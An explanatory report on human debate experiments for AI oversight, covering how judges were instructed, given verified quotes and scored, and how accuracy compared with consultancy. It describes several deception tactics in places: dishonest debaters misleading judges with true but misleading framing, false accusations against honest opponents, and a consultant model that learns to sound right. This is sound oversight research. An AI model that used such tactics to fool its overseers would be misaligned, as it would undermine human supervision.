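# How judges were instructed and trained in human debate experiments, and what raised their accuracy

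## The four human debate experiments and what they measured

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and try to expose each other's mistakes. A judge, who is a person who knows less than either system, then decides which answer is correct. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and New York University (NYU) ran four experiments with people in all three roles. They wanted to know whether judges would find the correct answer more often after reading or taking part in a debate than without one. They also gave judges various aids, including special instructions, excerpts from the source, the right to ask questions, scoring rules and feedback. Two of the experiments found no benefit from debate, one found a gain of ten percentage points, and the earliest ended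 without a published accuracy figure.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit of training AI systems on human judgement. A person who can't program a robot to do a backflip can still tell good backflips from bad ones, and can train the robot by rewarding the good ones. This stops working when the output has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system might point out the flaw, but its criticism could be misleading, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until the person has enough information to decide.

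In the simplest version of debate, two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner of this zero-sum game. Developers would train the systems by having them play against each other many times, which is how the strongest Go programs learned Go. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

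The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win will end up telling the truth, because its opponent can win by refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question that has to be settled separately for each setting, and they did not claim to have proved it for human judges.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of either point. Alice and Bob don't go through the beaches, the prices and the weather in each month. If both are skilled, each picks the line of argument most likely to win, so the outcome of that one line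 is evidence of how the others would have gone.

A mathematical example shows how much debate might help a judge. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below one billion, a count too long for the judge to make. She must also say how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again identifies the wrong part, and after about thirty rounds they are disputing whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) can settle any question in the class PSPACE by this kind of debate. The same judge checking a single unopposed answer can settle only questions in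 the class NP, which most theorists believe is much smaller. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy.

Human judges make mistakes, partly because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues supposed that debate fails below some level of judging ability, but they did not know whether people are above that level. In case people are below it, they listed things to try: taking a majority vote of several judges, finding the people who judge best, changing the instructions, teaching judges, and giving them practice. Most of the measures tried in the later experiments are versions of these.

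### People in the place of AI systems

No AI system of the time could sustain an argument in ordinary language, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed using people as the debaters as well as the judge. Researchers could learn which forms of debate work and apply the lessons once machines can argue. This is reasonable for the judge, who would be human in either case, but people are a less reliable substitute for AI debaters. Irving and Askell warned that if the debaters were unpractised, honesty might win only because nobody had yet learned to lie well.

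In the original game, both systems choose what to argue, and both may choose the truth. In the human experiments, the experimenters assign the sides, because people may tend to be honest whatever the reward. The honest debater defends the correct answer and the dishonest debater defends an incorrect one. Because the experimenters know which answer is correct, they can compute judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge favours the correct answer. Random guessing between two answers would give an average accuracy of 50%.

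The judge must also know less than the debaters. Otherwise the experimenters could just ask the judge the question, and a high score would not be evidence about supervising a more capable system. Ideally the debaters would reason better than the judge, as a future AI system might, but that is hard to arrange among people. Irving, Christiano and Amodei therefore gave the debaters more information instead, by showing them something the judge could not see. In their informal trial, this was a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters described it, drew rectangles on it, and could each reveal one pixel to the judge.

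The honest debater usually won that game. Irving and Askell were still wary of the result, because a judge could identify the dishonest debater by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People find it far easier to describe a real picture than to invent one, but a machine might not have the same difficulty.

They drew up conditions for a better task. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must sound plausible. A full proof must be too long to fit into the debate, because otherwise the honest debater could just write it out. The judge also needs some facts to check. For example, two people cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

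### QuALITY, the hidden passage and consultancy

Questions about a long story meet most of these conditions. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the texts are science fiction stories. The researchers hired 22 writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers. Crowdworkers then tested every question in two ways. Some had 45 seconds per question and could see the text for 40 of those seconds, enough to skim or search for a keyword. Others read the whole text without a time limit.

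The hard subset contains the 3,360 questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong but that the patient readers found clear and agreed on how to answer. Pang and colleagues later gave a sample of questions to new readers with unlimited time. The majority answer of three such readers was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 93.5% of all questions. A debate that brought judges close to 90% on the hard questions would therefore make them about as accurate as people who had read the story.

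For a debate, the experimenters keep two of the four answer options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. In the two NYU experiments of 2022, the judge could look at the story for a limited time. In 2023, only the debaters could read it. Because the plots are invented, general knowledge barely helps a judge who cannot see the story.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which reports the experiment with the hidden passage, compared debate with a condition called consultancy. In consultancy, the judge talks to one expert who has read the story and who argues for the correct answer half of the time. The judge sees which answer the consultant is defending and has to work out whether it is right, so a consultant who refused to answer questions would reveal that it was wrong. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as a single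 debater, so the judge has the same amount of material to read in either condition.

Consultancy is a deliberately pessimistic model of how developers commonly train AI systems today. A person rates the output of one system, and if the person cannot tell true from false, the system may learn to sound right whether or not it is. Michael and colleagues made this danger explicit by requiring half of the consultants to deceive the judge. A judge in consultancy can still exceed 50% accuracy by asking good questions and reading the quotations closely. In this design, the benefit of debate is the further accuracy gained by adding an opponent.

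### OpenAI, 2019: physics puzzles

A team at OpenAI ran the first of the four experiments in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but that most people get wrong. In one, the reader has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters had studied the physics and the judges had not, so the debaters' advantage was their understanding of the subject. The team had also tried questions about a text, with judges who saw only limited quotes from it, but preferred physics because judges had to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

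At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one. The second baseline resembles what NYU later called consultancy. The team dropped the plan because crowdworkers rushed through the tasks even after screening, and because the researchers suspected that judges and debaters needed to talk to each other.

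So they turned to more capable judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on one. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, claim it made no sense, or change the subject.

The team then aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It wanted honesty to have an advantage obvious to everyone taking part, and an advantage that large is much quicker to check for than a difference of a few points between two groups. From then on, the researchers worked mostly among themselves, looking for ways to exploit the current debate rules and then fixing them. By the end of the year, the debaters were splitting their arguments into parts, pursuing one disputed part at a time, and cross-examining each other.

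They published no accuracy figure for any version of the rules, so nobody outside the team can tell how close any version came to 90%, or whether later versions beat earlier ones. Michael and colleagues describe the work as small-scale experiments on tricky questions, aimed at the limits of optimal debate, which seems fair. The work is useful for the failures it found. In the last of these, an argument was so long or confusing that the honest debater, though sure it was wrong, could not find the faulty step.

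### NYU, 2022: one argument per side

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) returned to crowdworkers and comparisons between groups in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Fourteen experienced writers read texts from QuALITY and argued for an answer the researchers assigned, using at most 500 characters. They attached one to three snippets, short excerpts from the text, to each argument. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had defended, and five times as much if that answer was wrong, since a wrong answer is harder to defend.

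One question is about what shows the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The writer with the correct answer pointed out that Pond never expected to be a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The writer with the wrong answer pointed to the banquet where Pond received a gold watch but would have liked something more tangible. Both cited real lines from the story, and a reader who has not read the rest could find either answer convincing.

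The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They read the question and the two answers with no time limit, then started a 90-second timer, during which they could look at the whole passage. In one condition they had only the passage, in another they also had the snippets, and in the last they had the passage, the snippets and the arguments. Each judge switched between conditions during the experiment but never saw the same question in more than one. Three judges decided each question.

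Judges given both snippets and arguments were no more accurate than judges given snippets without arguments, so the arguments did not help. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had fooled hurried readers of QuALITY and that unhurried readers considered the best distractor. On these questions, accuracy was 73.3% with snippets and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. Accuracy was also slightly lower with arguments on the remaining questions. Judges with only the passage scored 68.0% on the first group, so the snippets seem to have helped somewhat.

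The 90-second limit for reading a passage and two arguments does not seem to explain the poor result. Pilot runs with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced nearly the same results, and half of the judges who had arguments submitted their answer within 57 seconds. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the problem was misleading claims going unchallenged, because each writer had worked without reference to the opposing argument. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

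### NYU, 2022: counter-arguments

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added the missing replies by hiring writers to produce one counter-argument, with its own snippets, to each existing argument. To get better judges, they ran a pilot with 32 freelancers and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds.

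Each judge gave one judgment after reading the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments. For comparison, judges also answered questions with the passage and the snippets but no arguments. They marked their choice on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant abstaining.

Judges without arguments chose correctly 74.8% of the time in both judgments. Judges with arguments chose correctly 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The remaining judgments were errors or abstentions. When the researchers made abstaining more attractive, judges with arguments again did no better than judges without them. Excluding abstentions, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of the arguments or the counter-arguments on how often judges were right.

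With only sixteen judges, the experiment could miss a benefit of two or three points. A benefit as large as the one hoped for in the 2018 proposal would probably have shown up, but judges did slightly worse with the arguments than without them. Poor writing does not seem to explain this result. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments for quality, the average was above 7 out of 10, and arguments for correct answers scored higher than those for wrong ones. However, the exchange still stopped after one reply, so writers could not defend arguments that had been attacked and judges could not ask questions.

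### NYU, 2023: debate against consultancy

Michael and colleagues changed many parts of the experiment at once. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the NYU debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The questions were about science fiction stories and came from QuALITY's hard subset, limited to those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story would settle, since the honest debater could have won those with a single quotation.

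The judge begins a debate by stating how probable each answer seems. Both debaters then write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Then the judge and the two debaters write in turn until the judge decides to stop. A debater has 750 characters per turn, and up to 250 of them may be verified quotes, which are excerpts that the software marks as copied word for word from the hidden passage. The judge sees the debaters' new statements only after both have submitted them, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would reveal who they are.

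The judges began most debates undecided, with an opening estimate between 45% and 55% in 91% of them. By the end of an average debate, they had seen 3.5% of the story.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that if debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. In consultancy, a dishonest expert deceived the judge 40% of the time.

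The debaters doubted some of QuALITY's official answers, and Michael and colleagues used their ratings to estimate that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy. Judges in consultancy scored 18.5 points below that, and adding an opponent closed a little more than half of the gap.

### The dispute over the ten points

Critics objected that an effect of this size, with a p-value just under the conventional limit of 0.05, is close to no result at all. The objection has some merit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, computed from the published percentages and sample sizes, runs from about zero to about 20 points, and the p-value would have exceeded 0.05 if a handful of decisions had gone the other way. The researchers also repeated debate and consultancy with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as the expert, which made four conditions in all. With GPT-4, accuracy was 78%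 in debate and 80% in consultancy, not a meaningful difference. One marginal success is less impressive when there are several pairs of conditions to compare. However, the human comparison was the main one in the study, so it would be harsh to treat its result as one chance success among many comparisons.

The p-value of 0.04 was calculated as if the 250 decisions were independent, each with a different judge, question and story. But a small group of people made all of them, some judges are better than others, and the mix of judges differed between debate and consultancy. If the better judges happened to judge more of the debates, debate would look better than consultancy even if the format itself made no difference.

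Michael and colleagues checked for this by fitting a statistical model that gives each judge an individual level of skill and testing whether a gap between the conditions remained. It did, with a p-value of 0.0487. Under the model, a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy, nearly the same gap as in the raw figures. They also found little sign that outcomes clustered by story or by question.

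The check does not correct for the order of data collection. Debates began in February 2023, and the researchers only developed consultancy in June. It is hard to say which condition this order favoured. Judges had months of practice by the time they met a consultant, which should have favoured consultancy, but that practice was in judging debates, and they were still learning how to question a lone expert.

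Samuel Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar, who both worked on the study, had co-authored a null result the year before, so the group did not report only successes. An informed opponent probably does help a judge who cannot see the source, but 250 decisions are too few to estimate precisely how much.

### Why 2022 and 2023 came out differently

Michael and colleagues name three differences between their design and the earlier ones, and give a reason why each could matter.

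Their first explanation is the length of the debates. In 2022 the exchange ended after one or two statements per side, so a writer could make a claim and never have to defend it. In 2023 the debate could always go another round, so a debater who lied risked having the opponent expose the lie.

The 2022 and 2023 experiments also differed in judge interaction, the judge's right to question the debaters and make requests during the debate. The 2022 judges read finished texts, whereas judges in 2023 could say what confused them and the debaters could respond.

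The third difference is that the 2022 judges could search the story themselves, while the 2023 judges had only the arguments. The 2022 judges may have learned as much from skimming the story as from the arguments. If so, they had little reason to pay attention to the arguments.

All three explanations are plausible, and the data can't distinguish between them. A debate can be short or open-ended, with or without questions from the judge, and with the passage visible or hidden. The NYU experiments measured accuracy in only two of the eight possible combinations, and the 2023 debates differed from the 2022 debates in all three respects. The researchers also piloted open-ended debates without judge interaction in the autumn of 2022, but only described how those debates went wrong. The participants changed too, from crowdworkers and freelancers in 2022 to mostly competitive debaters in 2023.

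The results also shouldn't be compared directly because the experiments measured gains over different baselines. In 2022 the baseline was judges who had the passage and the snippets but no arguments, so the experiments tested whether arguments add anything to evidence. In 2023 the baseline was consultancy, so the experiment tested whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert. No judge in 2023 worked from the quotes alone. Arguments may add little to well-chosen evidence, and one expert may also be more dangerous than two, in which case all three NYU results would be true. Michael and colleagues say that their absolute accuracy figures are not comparable with those of 2022.

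### What counts as evidence that a measure worked

The same difficulty affects every aid that the experimenters gave to judges. For instance, the 2023 judges had a scoring rule and were more accurate than the 2022 crowdworkers, who had no such rule, but so much else differed that we can't tell from this comparison whether the rule helped.

In the rest of this report, a measure has *measurably raised accuracy* only if researchers compared judges who had it with similar judges who did not, and the judges who had it were more accurate by a margin that chance would not readily explain. The same judges can be in both groups, as in the 2022 experiments, as long as they answer comparable questions with and without the measure.

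Other evidence is weaker. If judges improve after a measure is introduced, the measure may be the cause, or they may just have got used to the task. Correlations are weaker still. Judges who use an aid more may score higher because careful people both use aids and judge well. Participants' impressions are the weakest evidence. A judge who found questions helpful can usefully explain how they helped, but not how many more debates judges got right because of them. Nearly everything the OpenAI team reported in 2019 is evidence of this last kind.

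The table lists the measures in each experiment, and separates those that all judges had from those that the researchers varied while recording accuracy.

| Experiment | Measures in use for the judges | What the researchers varied, with accuracy figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 (physics puzzles) | Abler judges in place of crowdworkers; judges' questions; an instruction to assume that one debater is wholly honest; cross-examination between debaters | Nothing: the rules changed from version to version without published figures |
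| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn, 2022 | Reading test for judges; bonus for each correct answer; correctness feedback after each task | Snippets; arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn, 2022 | Snippets; selection of the best half of the pilot judges | Arguments; counter-arguments; strength of the incentive to abstain |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Verified quotes; judges' questions; a scoring rule with a charge for each extra round; correctness feedback and group review of mistakes | An opposing debater (debate or consultancy); human or AI experts |

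Judges in the 2023 consultancies had the same quotes, questions, scoring rule and feedback as judges in the debates. These may have contributed a lot to the 84% accuracy in debates, but the experiment didn't test judges without them. The ten-point difference between debate and consultancy is therefore evidence only about the effect of having an opposing debater.

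## What judges were told to assume about the debaters

The simplest of the other aids is an instruction on how to read the debate. OpenAI told its judges to rule against a debater they caught saying something false, while NYU told its judges to treat a falsehood as one more piece of evidence, so they could still side with the debater who said it.

### OpenAI's assumption that one debater is honest

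By the end of 2019, the OpenAI team was telling judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater who has clearly lied or misled the judge must therefore lose, because the other one has to be the honest one. A claim that both debaters accept counts as true, since an honest debater would have objected to a false one. The judge rules only on the narrow claim still in dispute in the final round and uses the earlier rounds for context.

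The instruction means judges don't have to compare the overall strength of two arguments, which they do badly. The team thought this could be much harder than detecting evidence of a lie. Someone who knows no physics, for example, can't easily weigh two long explanations of a melting ice cube, but may notice that one debater has contradicted himself.

The judge therefore leaves most of the argument unchecked. In the prime-counting example from the 2018 proposal, the judge tests one number and accepts the other counts because Bob hasn't disputed them. Beth Barnes, one of the OpenAI researchers, said in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a transcript need not be convincing by itself. It convinces only a judge who assumes that unchallenged claims are correct.

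### Why the assumption doesn't have to be true

The OpenAI team knew that two AI systems trained to win might both lie. It justified the instruction by considering which strategy would win if judges followed it.

The judge follows the same instruction in every debate, so the debaters are playing a game with fixed rules. Suppose an honest debater beats any dishonest one more than half of the time. A debater who lies against an honest opponent then wins less than half of the time, and would do better by being honest. If both debaters lie, at least one of them wins no more than half of the time and would also do better by being honest. Neither debater has a reason to change only if both are honest. Systems that have learned to play as well as possible will therefore be honest, which makes the judge's assumption true. It doesn't matter how the judge decides between two liars, because the best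 players don't lie.

This reasoning seems sound, but it depends on the assumption that honesty beats every dishonest strategy. The dishonest debater in the human debates can't switch sides, so these debates can only test that assumption.

The argument also depends on judges following their instructions. Barnes told Filan that the team had basically assumed they would and hadn't thought much about debaters persuading judges not to follow the rules. Her example, which she called silly, was a debater who ignores the question and warns of horrible suffering unless the judge picks the right side.

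### OpenAI's doubts

One of the team's worries was that the instruction might not work for training an AI system to be honest. A system improves in small steps and is unlikely to start out perfectly honest. The instruction lets judges choose between an honest debater and a liar, but not between a debater who lies five times and one who lies twice. If judges choose more or less at random in such debates, a system gets no reward for lying less and may never reach the complete honesty that would win. The debater who lies more often will usually be caught first, which partly solves the problem, but only if judges punish every false statement, including those that have nothing to do with the answer.

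The team was also unsure what a judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection. If the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning, they gain by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, true or not. The honest debater should contest it only if that gives them a better chance of winning than conceding. If they would have an 85% chance after contesting a false objection and a 90% chance after conceding it, they should concede. A judge who takes the concession as an admission would then believe something untrue.

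A better instruction is hard to write because the problem is circular. How much a judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, and debaters decide when to concede by guessing how much the judge will infer from it. The team gave judges guidance for debates that ended with every objection conceded, but was fairly sure the guidance was wrong.

Treating unchallenged claims as true also fails against the long, confusing arguments of late 2019, because the honest debater can't find a faulty step to challenge.

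### NYU's instruction

Michael and colleagues asked judges how likely each answer was to be the one the question writer had marked correct. A scoring rule rewarded accurate probabilities, and lying carried no automatic penalty. They presented this as a departure from the 2018 proposal, which they read as requiring a judge to vote against any debater caught in a lie.

The NYU researchers accepted that the stricter rule makes sense for debaters who play perfectly. Their own debaters were strong but sometimes misread the story, and a judge who can't see the story often can't tell a lie from a mistake, or even from a true statement that the opponent has misrepresented. Under NYU's instruction, the judge has to consider how skilled the debaters are and how they tend to behave. The researchers also wanted to see what norms judges would develop on their own.

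OpenAI required its honest debater to be honest throughout, but NYU never specified what strategies debaters could use, so its honest debater was free to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) points out that in experiments that assign sides, a debater given the true answer need not even believe it. An NYU judge who assumed that one debater never lied would sometimes have been wrong.

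The drawback of NYU's approach is that when judges can't treat silence as agreement, debaters have to prove more of their claims, and a short debate can settle less. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side had proved its argument. They expected that as debaters improved, judges could infer more from a failure to refute a claim, and that penalising exposed lies would become more useful.

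### The norm against lying that formed anyway

The NYU judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues describe dishonest debaters who convinced the judge that the honest debater had lied, and honest debaters who made real mistakes, such as one who misread part of the story "Jupiter's Joke".

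In at least one debate, the honest debater lied. The question was about the relationship between Perat, a military commander who can read minds, and Evelyn, who has entered his compound under a false identity. The correct answer was that Perat trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him. The dishonest debater claimed that Perat had manipulated her, citing as proof that he had made her shoot her father. The honest debater replied that another woman had fired the shot while Evelyn watched.

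After the second round, the judge gave the correct answer a 75% probability. The debaters then spent two more rounds arguing about the shooting, and the honest debater never produced a quote that placed another woman at the scene. The judge ended 99% sure of the wrong answer. The honest debater might have done better to admit the point and go back to whether Perat trusted Evelyn, since who fired the shot doesn't settle that.

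Cases like this seem to have been rare. The researchers found that the honest debater had said something false and been exposed in 8% of the wrongly decided debates, or about two of about two dozen. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence.

The researchers classified only wrong decisions, so the 8% doesn't show whether the norm did more harm than good. They didn't count the debates in which catching the dishonest debater in a lie led the judge to choose correctly, or report how often an exposed honest debater won anyway.

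### How much an exposed falsehood proves

An example with invented numbers shows why these missing counts matter. Suppose judges catch dishonest debaters in a falsehood in 50% of debates and honest debaters in 10%, and that catching one debater doesn't change the chance of catching the other. In 100 debates, judges will catch only the dishonest debater in 45 (50% of the 90 in which the honest one isn't caught) and only the honest debater in 5. So when judges catch exactly one debater, it is the dishonest one 90% of the time.

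If honest debaters make more mistakes, and judges catch them in 30% of debates, the judge will catch only the dishonest debater in 35 debates and only the honest one in 15. The figure then falls to 70%. The table also includes a case in which dishonest debaters are more careful. All of its numbers are invented.

| How often judges catch the dishonest debater | How often judges catch the honest debater | Only the dishonest debater caught, per 100 debates | Only the honest debater caught, per 100 debates | Chance that a debater caught alone is the dishonest one |
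|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 50% | 30% | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 20% | 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% |

In each case, an exposed falsehood is evidence against the debater who said it. But a judge who follows an absolute rule ignores all the other evidence in the debate. Suppose that evidence alone would make the judge 80% sure that the exposed debater has the correct answer. With the catch rates in the first row, the falsehood outweighs that evidence, and the exposed debater is the dishonest one with a probability of about 69%. With the rates in the second row, it doesn't, and the exposed debater is the honest one with a probability of about 63%. A judge who follows the rule will get most debates of this second kind wrong.

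The absolute rule is completely safe only if judges never conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an honest debater said something false. It is nearly safe if this happens so rarely that the rest of the debate could hardly ever outweigh a falsehood as evidence of dishonesty. That may be true of the ideal debaters in OpenAI's argument, but NYU's debaters were people who had read a confusing story and were writing to a character limit. The rule also makes false accusations more attractive, because a debater who convinces the judge that an honest opponent lied wins outright.

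The rule would also change how often debaters say false things. Honest debaters would probably check their claims more carefully, which makes the rule safer. Dishonest debaters would try to mislead without saying anything false, as in the last row of the table. The judge would then catch exactly one debater in only 26 of 100 debates, and that debater would be the dishonest one in 69% of those.

The OpenAI team had already seen that dishonest debaters often broke a physics problem down in the wrong way and then filled in the steps with claims that were each true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also argues, on theoretical grounds, that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it. OpenAI's instruction counts misleading the judge as an offence, but a judge who doesn't understand the subject will find it harder to establish that a true statement is misleading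 than that a statement is false.

### Ambiguous questions

The two instructions also give the judge different tasks when a question has no clear answer. The OpenAI team first asked judges whether claims were true or false, but found that some claims are neither. Barnes gave Filan the standard philosophical example, "the king of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. The team then asked judges to pick the better of two answers instead. This lets a debater who is unsure give a cautious answer and win by showing that the opponent's answer is overconfident.

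However, an answer can be true and still unhelpful. Filan is an Australian citizen who lives in the United States. If someone asks whether he is Australian because they want to know where he lives, a truthful "yes" will mislead them. Which answer is "better" therefore depends on why the judge is asking. Barnes noted that deciding this soon involves ethics, since a debater can argue that choosing a certain answer will have good consequences. The team mostly avoided the problem by choosing physics puzzles with clear answers, but it had trouble with several promising questions after finding a reasonable case for a different answer.

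NYU's judges had a more definite target, which was the answer each question's writer had marked as correct, even if the question was vague or the writer had made a mistake. The researchers explained to debaters and judges how the questions had been written, so that they could consider the writer's likely intentions and errors.

This mattered in a debate about the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in a story called "Rx". The options were "blood, brain" and "unknown". In the story, the two services stand for medicine and surgery, so both options were wrong. The dishonest debater admitted this at the start, quoted the line that proved it, and argued that the writer had probably meant "blood, brain". The honest debater claimed that the doctors had no specialties and shared the work equally. The dishonest debater called this a lie and quoted the story against it. The judge was thoroughly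 confused but still put 60% on "unknown", the answer marked correct.

A judge who believed that accusation and applied OpenAI's rule would have chosen "blood, brain", which was false and was not the marked answer. Under NYU's instruction, the judge could doubt the honest debater's account and still prefer that debater's answer.

But predicting what a question writer had in mind is partly a test-taking skill. In one consultancy, the judge had to decide what people mainly gain from having their bodies altered for life on other planets. The options were superhuman powers, or efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Before reading any argument, the judge leaned slightly towards the second option, partly because it seemed too clever for someone to have invented as a wrong answer. The guess was right, but it wasn't based on anything in the story.

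Such guesses can't explain much of the judges' success, since most judges began their debates close to 50%. But doubtful questions were common enough to matter. Debaters rated the marked answer as fully arguable 10% of the time and as probably or definitely wrong another 3%.

When someone asks an AI system a question in real life, no answer has been marked correct in advance. Michael and colleagues say that the meaning of an unclear question must then come from the person asking it, including their situation, values and reasons for asking. The debaters might have to find these out before they commit to an answer. This would give a dishonest debater a new opportunity to talk the judge into a reading of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

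### The comparison that nobody has reported

None of the four human-only experiments compared the two instructions. OpenAI published no accuracy figures, and every judge in the 2023 experiment received NYU's instruction. Michael and colleagues left the comparison to future work and suggested letting judges announce that they would penalise lies as heavily as possible, so researchers could see which norms work best.

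A limited search for later work, including papers from 2025 and 2026, found no such test. The closest result was an experiment with human judges and AI debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. The researchers varied, among other things, whether judges decided alone, discussed the debate or voted as a group, but they do not list an instruction about honesty among the variations.

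Their design would suit the missing test, because each participant judged only one debate and couldn't carry habits from one instruction to the other. Researchers could show the same debates to two groups and change only the instruction. If accuracy were close to NYU's, they would need roughly 250 judgments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Changing the wording probably has a smaller effect than adding an opponent did, and detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,000 judgments per group.

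## Verified quotes from a text the judge cannot read

An instruction about lying only helps a judge who can sometimes tell that a statement is false. Without verified quotes, a judge who can't read the story has nothing to compare the debaters' statements with. A dishonest debater could invent whole scenes, and the honest debater could only deny them. In the 2023 NYU experiment, software checked the wording of quotes against the story, so judges could rely on the verified ones.

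### What the software checks

Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, or about 45 words. Michael and colleagues chose these limits after pilot debates in which people did not use all of a longer allowance and struggled to fit a complete argument into a shorter one. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of a typical story per round.

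The software highlights each verified quote in yellow and adds numbers that give its position in the story. A panel beside the debate lists all the quotes so far from both debaters in story order, which gives the judge a partial outline of the plot. The numbers also show how much text lies between two quotes, so the judge can ask for an exact stretch of it. Debaters can type out lines without having the software mark them, but then the judge must trust them that the lines are real.

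The highlighting guarantees only that these words appear at this point in the story. They may be irrelevant, the next sentence may change their meaning, or the debater may have misunderstood them.

Two writers can use the same quote to support different answers, as in an example from Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment of 2022. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. In the story, the ship's machine begs a man not to hurt himself because its masters will be displeased. Both writers quoted this passage. One used it to argue that the machine wants to deliver the humans unharmed to its masters, which was the correct answer. The other argued that masters who want unharmed captives are probably bounty hunters.

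The first writer also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quote can prove this, because a quote can only show that something is in the text. A judge who can't search the story has to trust the writer, or wait to see whether the opponent can quote a passage that mentions one.

### A debate about "The Cool War"

"The Cool War" is a story about Pashkov, a Russian spy, and his American rival, Colonel James, who has had surgery to look like him. In Stockholm, Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The question was why he did this. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

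The dishonest debater had the more obvious quote. At the start of the sale, Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later scene in which guards have arrested two Cuban agents, who claim that a fat little Russian framed them. After the first round, the judge assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer, partly because they had overlooked the mention of weapons in the honest debater's quote.

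The dishonest debater had quoted two separate parts of the sale, and the judge asked for everything from the start of one to the end of the other. The debater responded with lines from later in the scene, so the judge asked again. In the third round, the debater quoted most of the missing text, in which Pashkov slips an invoice from the Cubans' table into his pocket just before he asks what ammunition they need.

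In the same round, the honest debater showed that Pashkov leaves that invoice in a stolen car and that a captain later reports both as evidence against the Cubans. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the correct answer, explaining that all of the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the opponent hadn't contested any of it.

The order of the quotes helped the judge here, but it is weak evidence of a motive. Pashkov could have sold the weapons to cause trouble for the Americans and decided only later to frame his customers. The invoice is stronger evidence, because he took it during the sale. The judge's explanation doesn't mention this, so it's unclear how much the missing text influenced the decision.

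The software had correctly verified that the line about disturbances came from the text. The dishonest debater, by mistake or as a trick, treated a spy's remark to his customers as a sincere statement of his aims. When two GPT-4 debaters argued about the same question, both quoted this line in their opening statements to support opposite answers.

### The comparison from 2022

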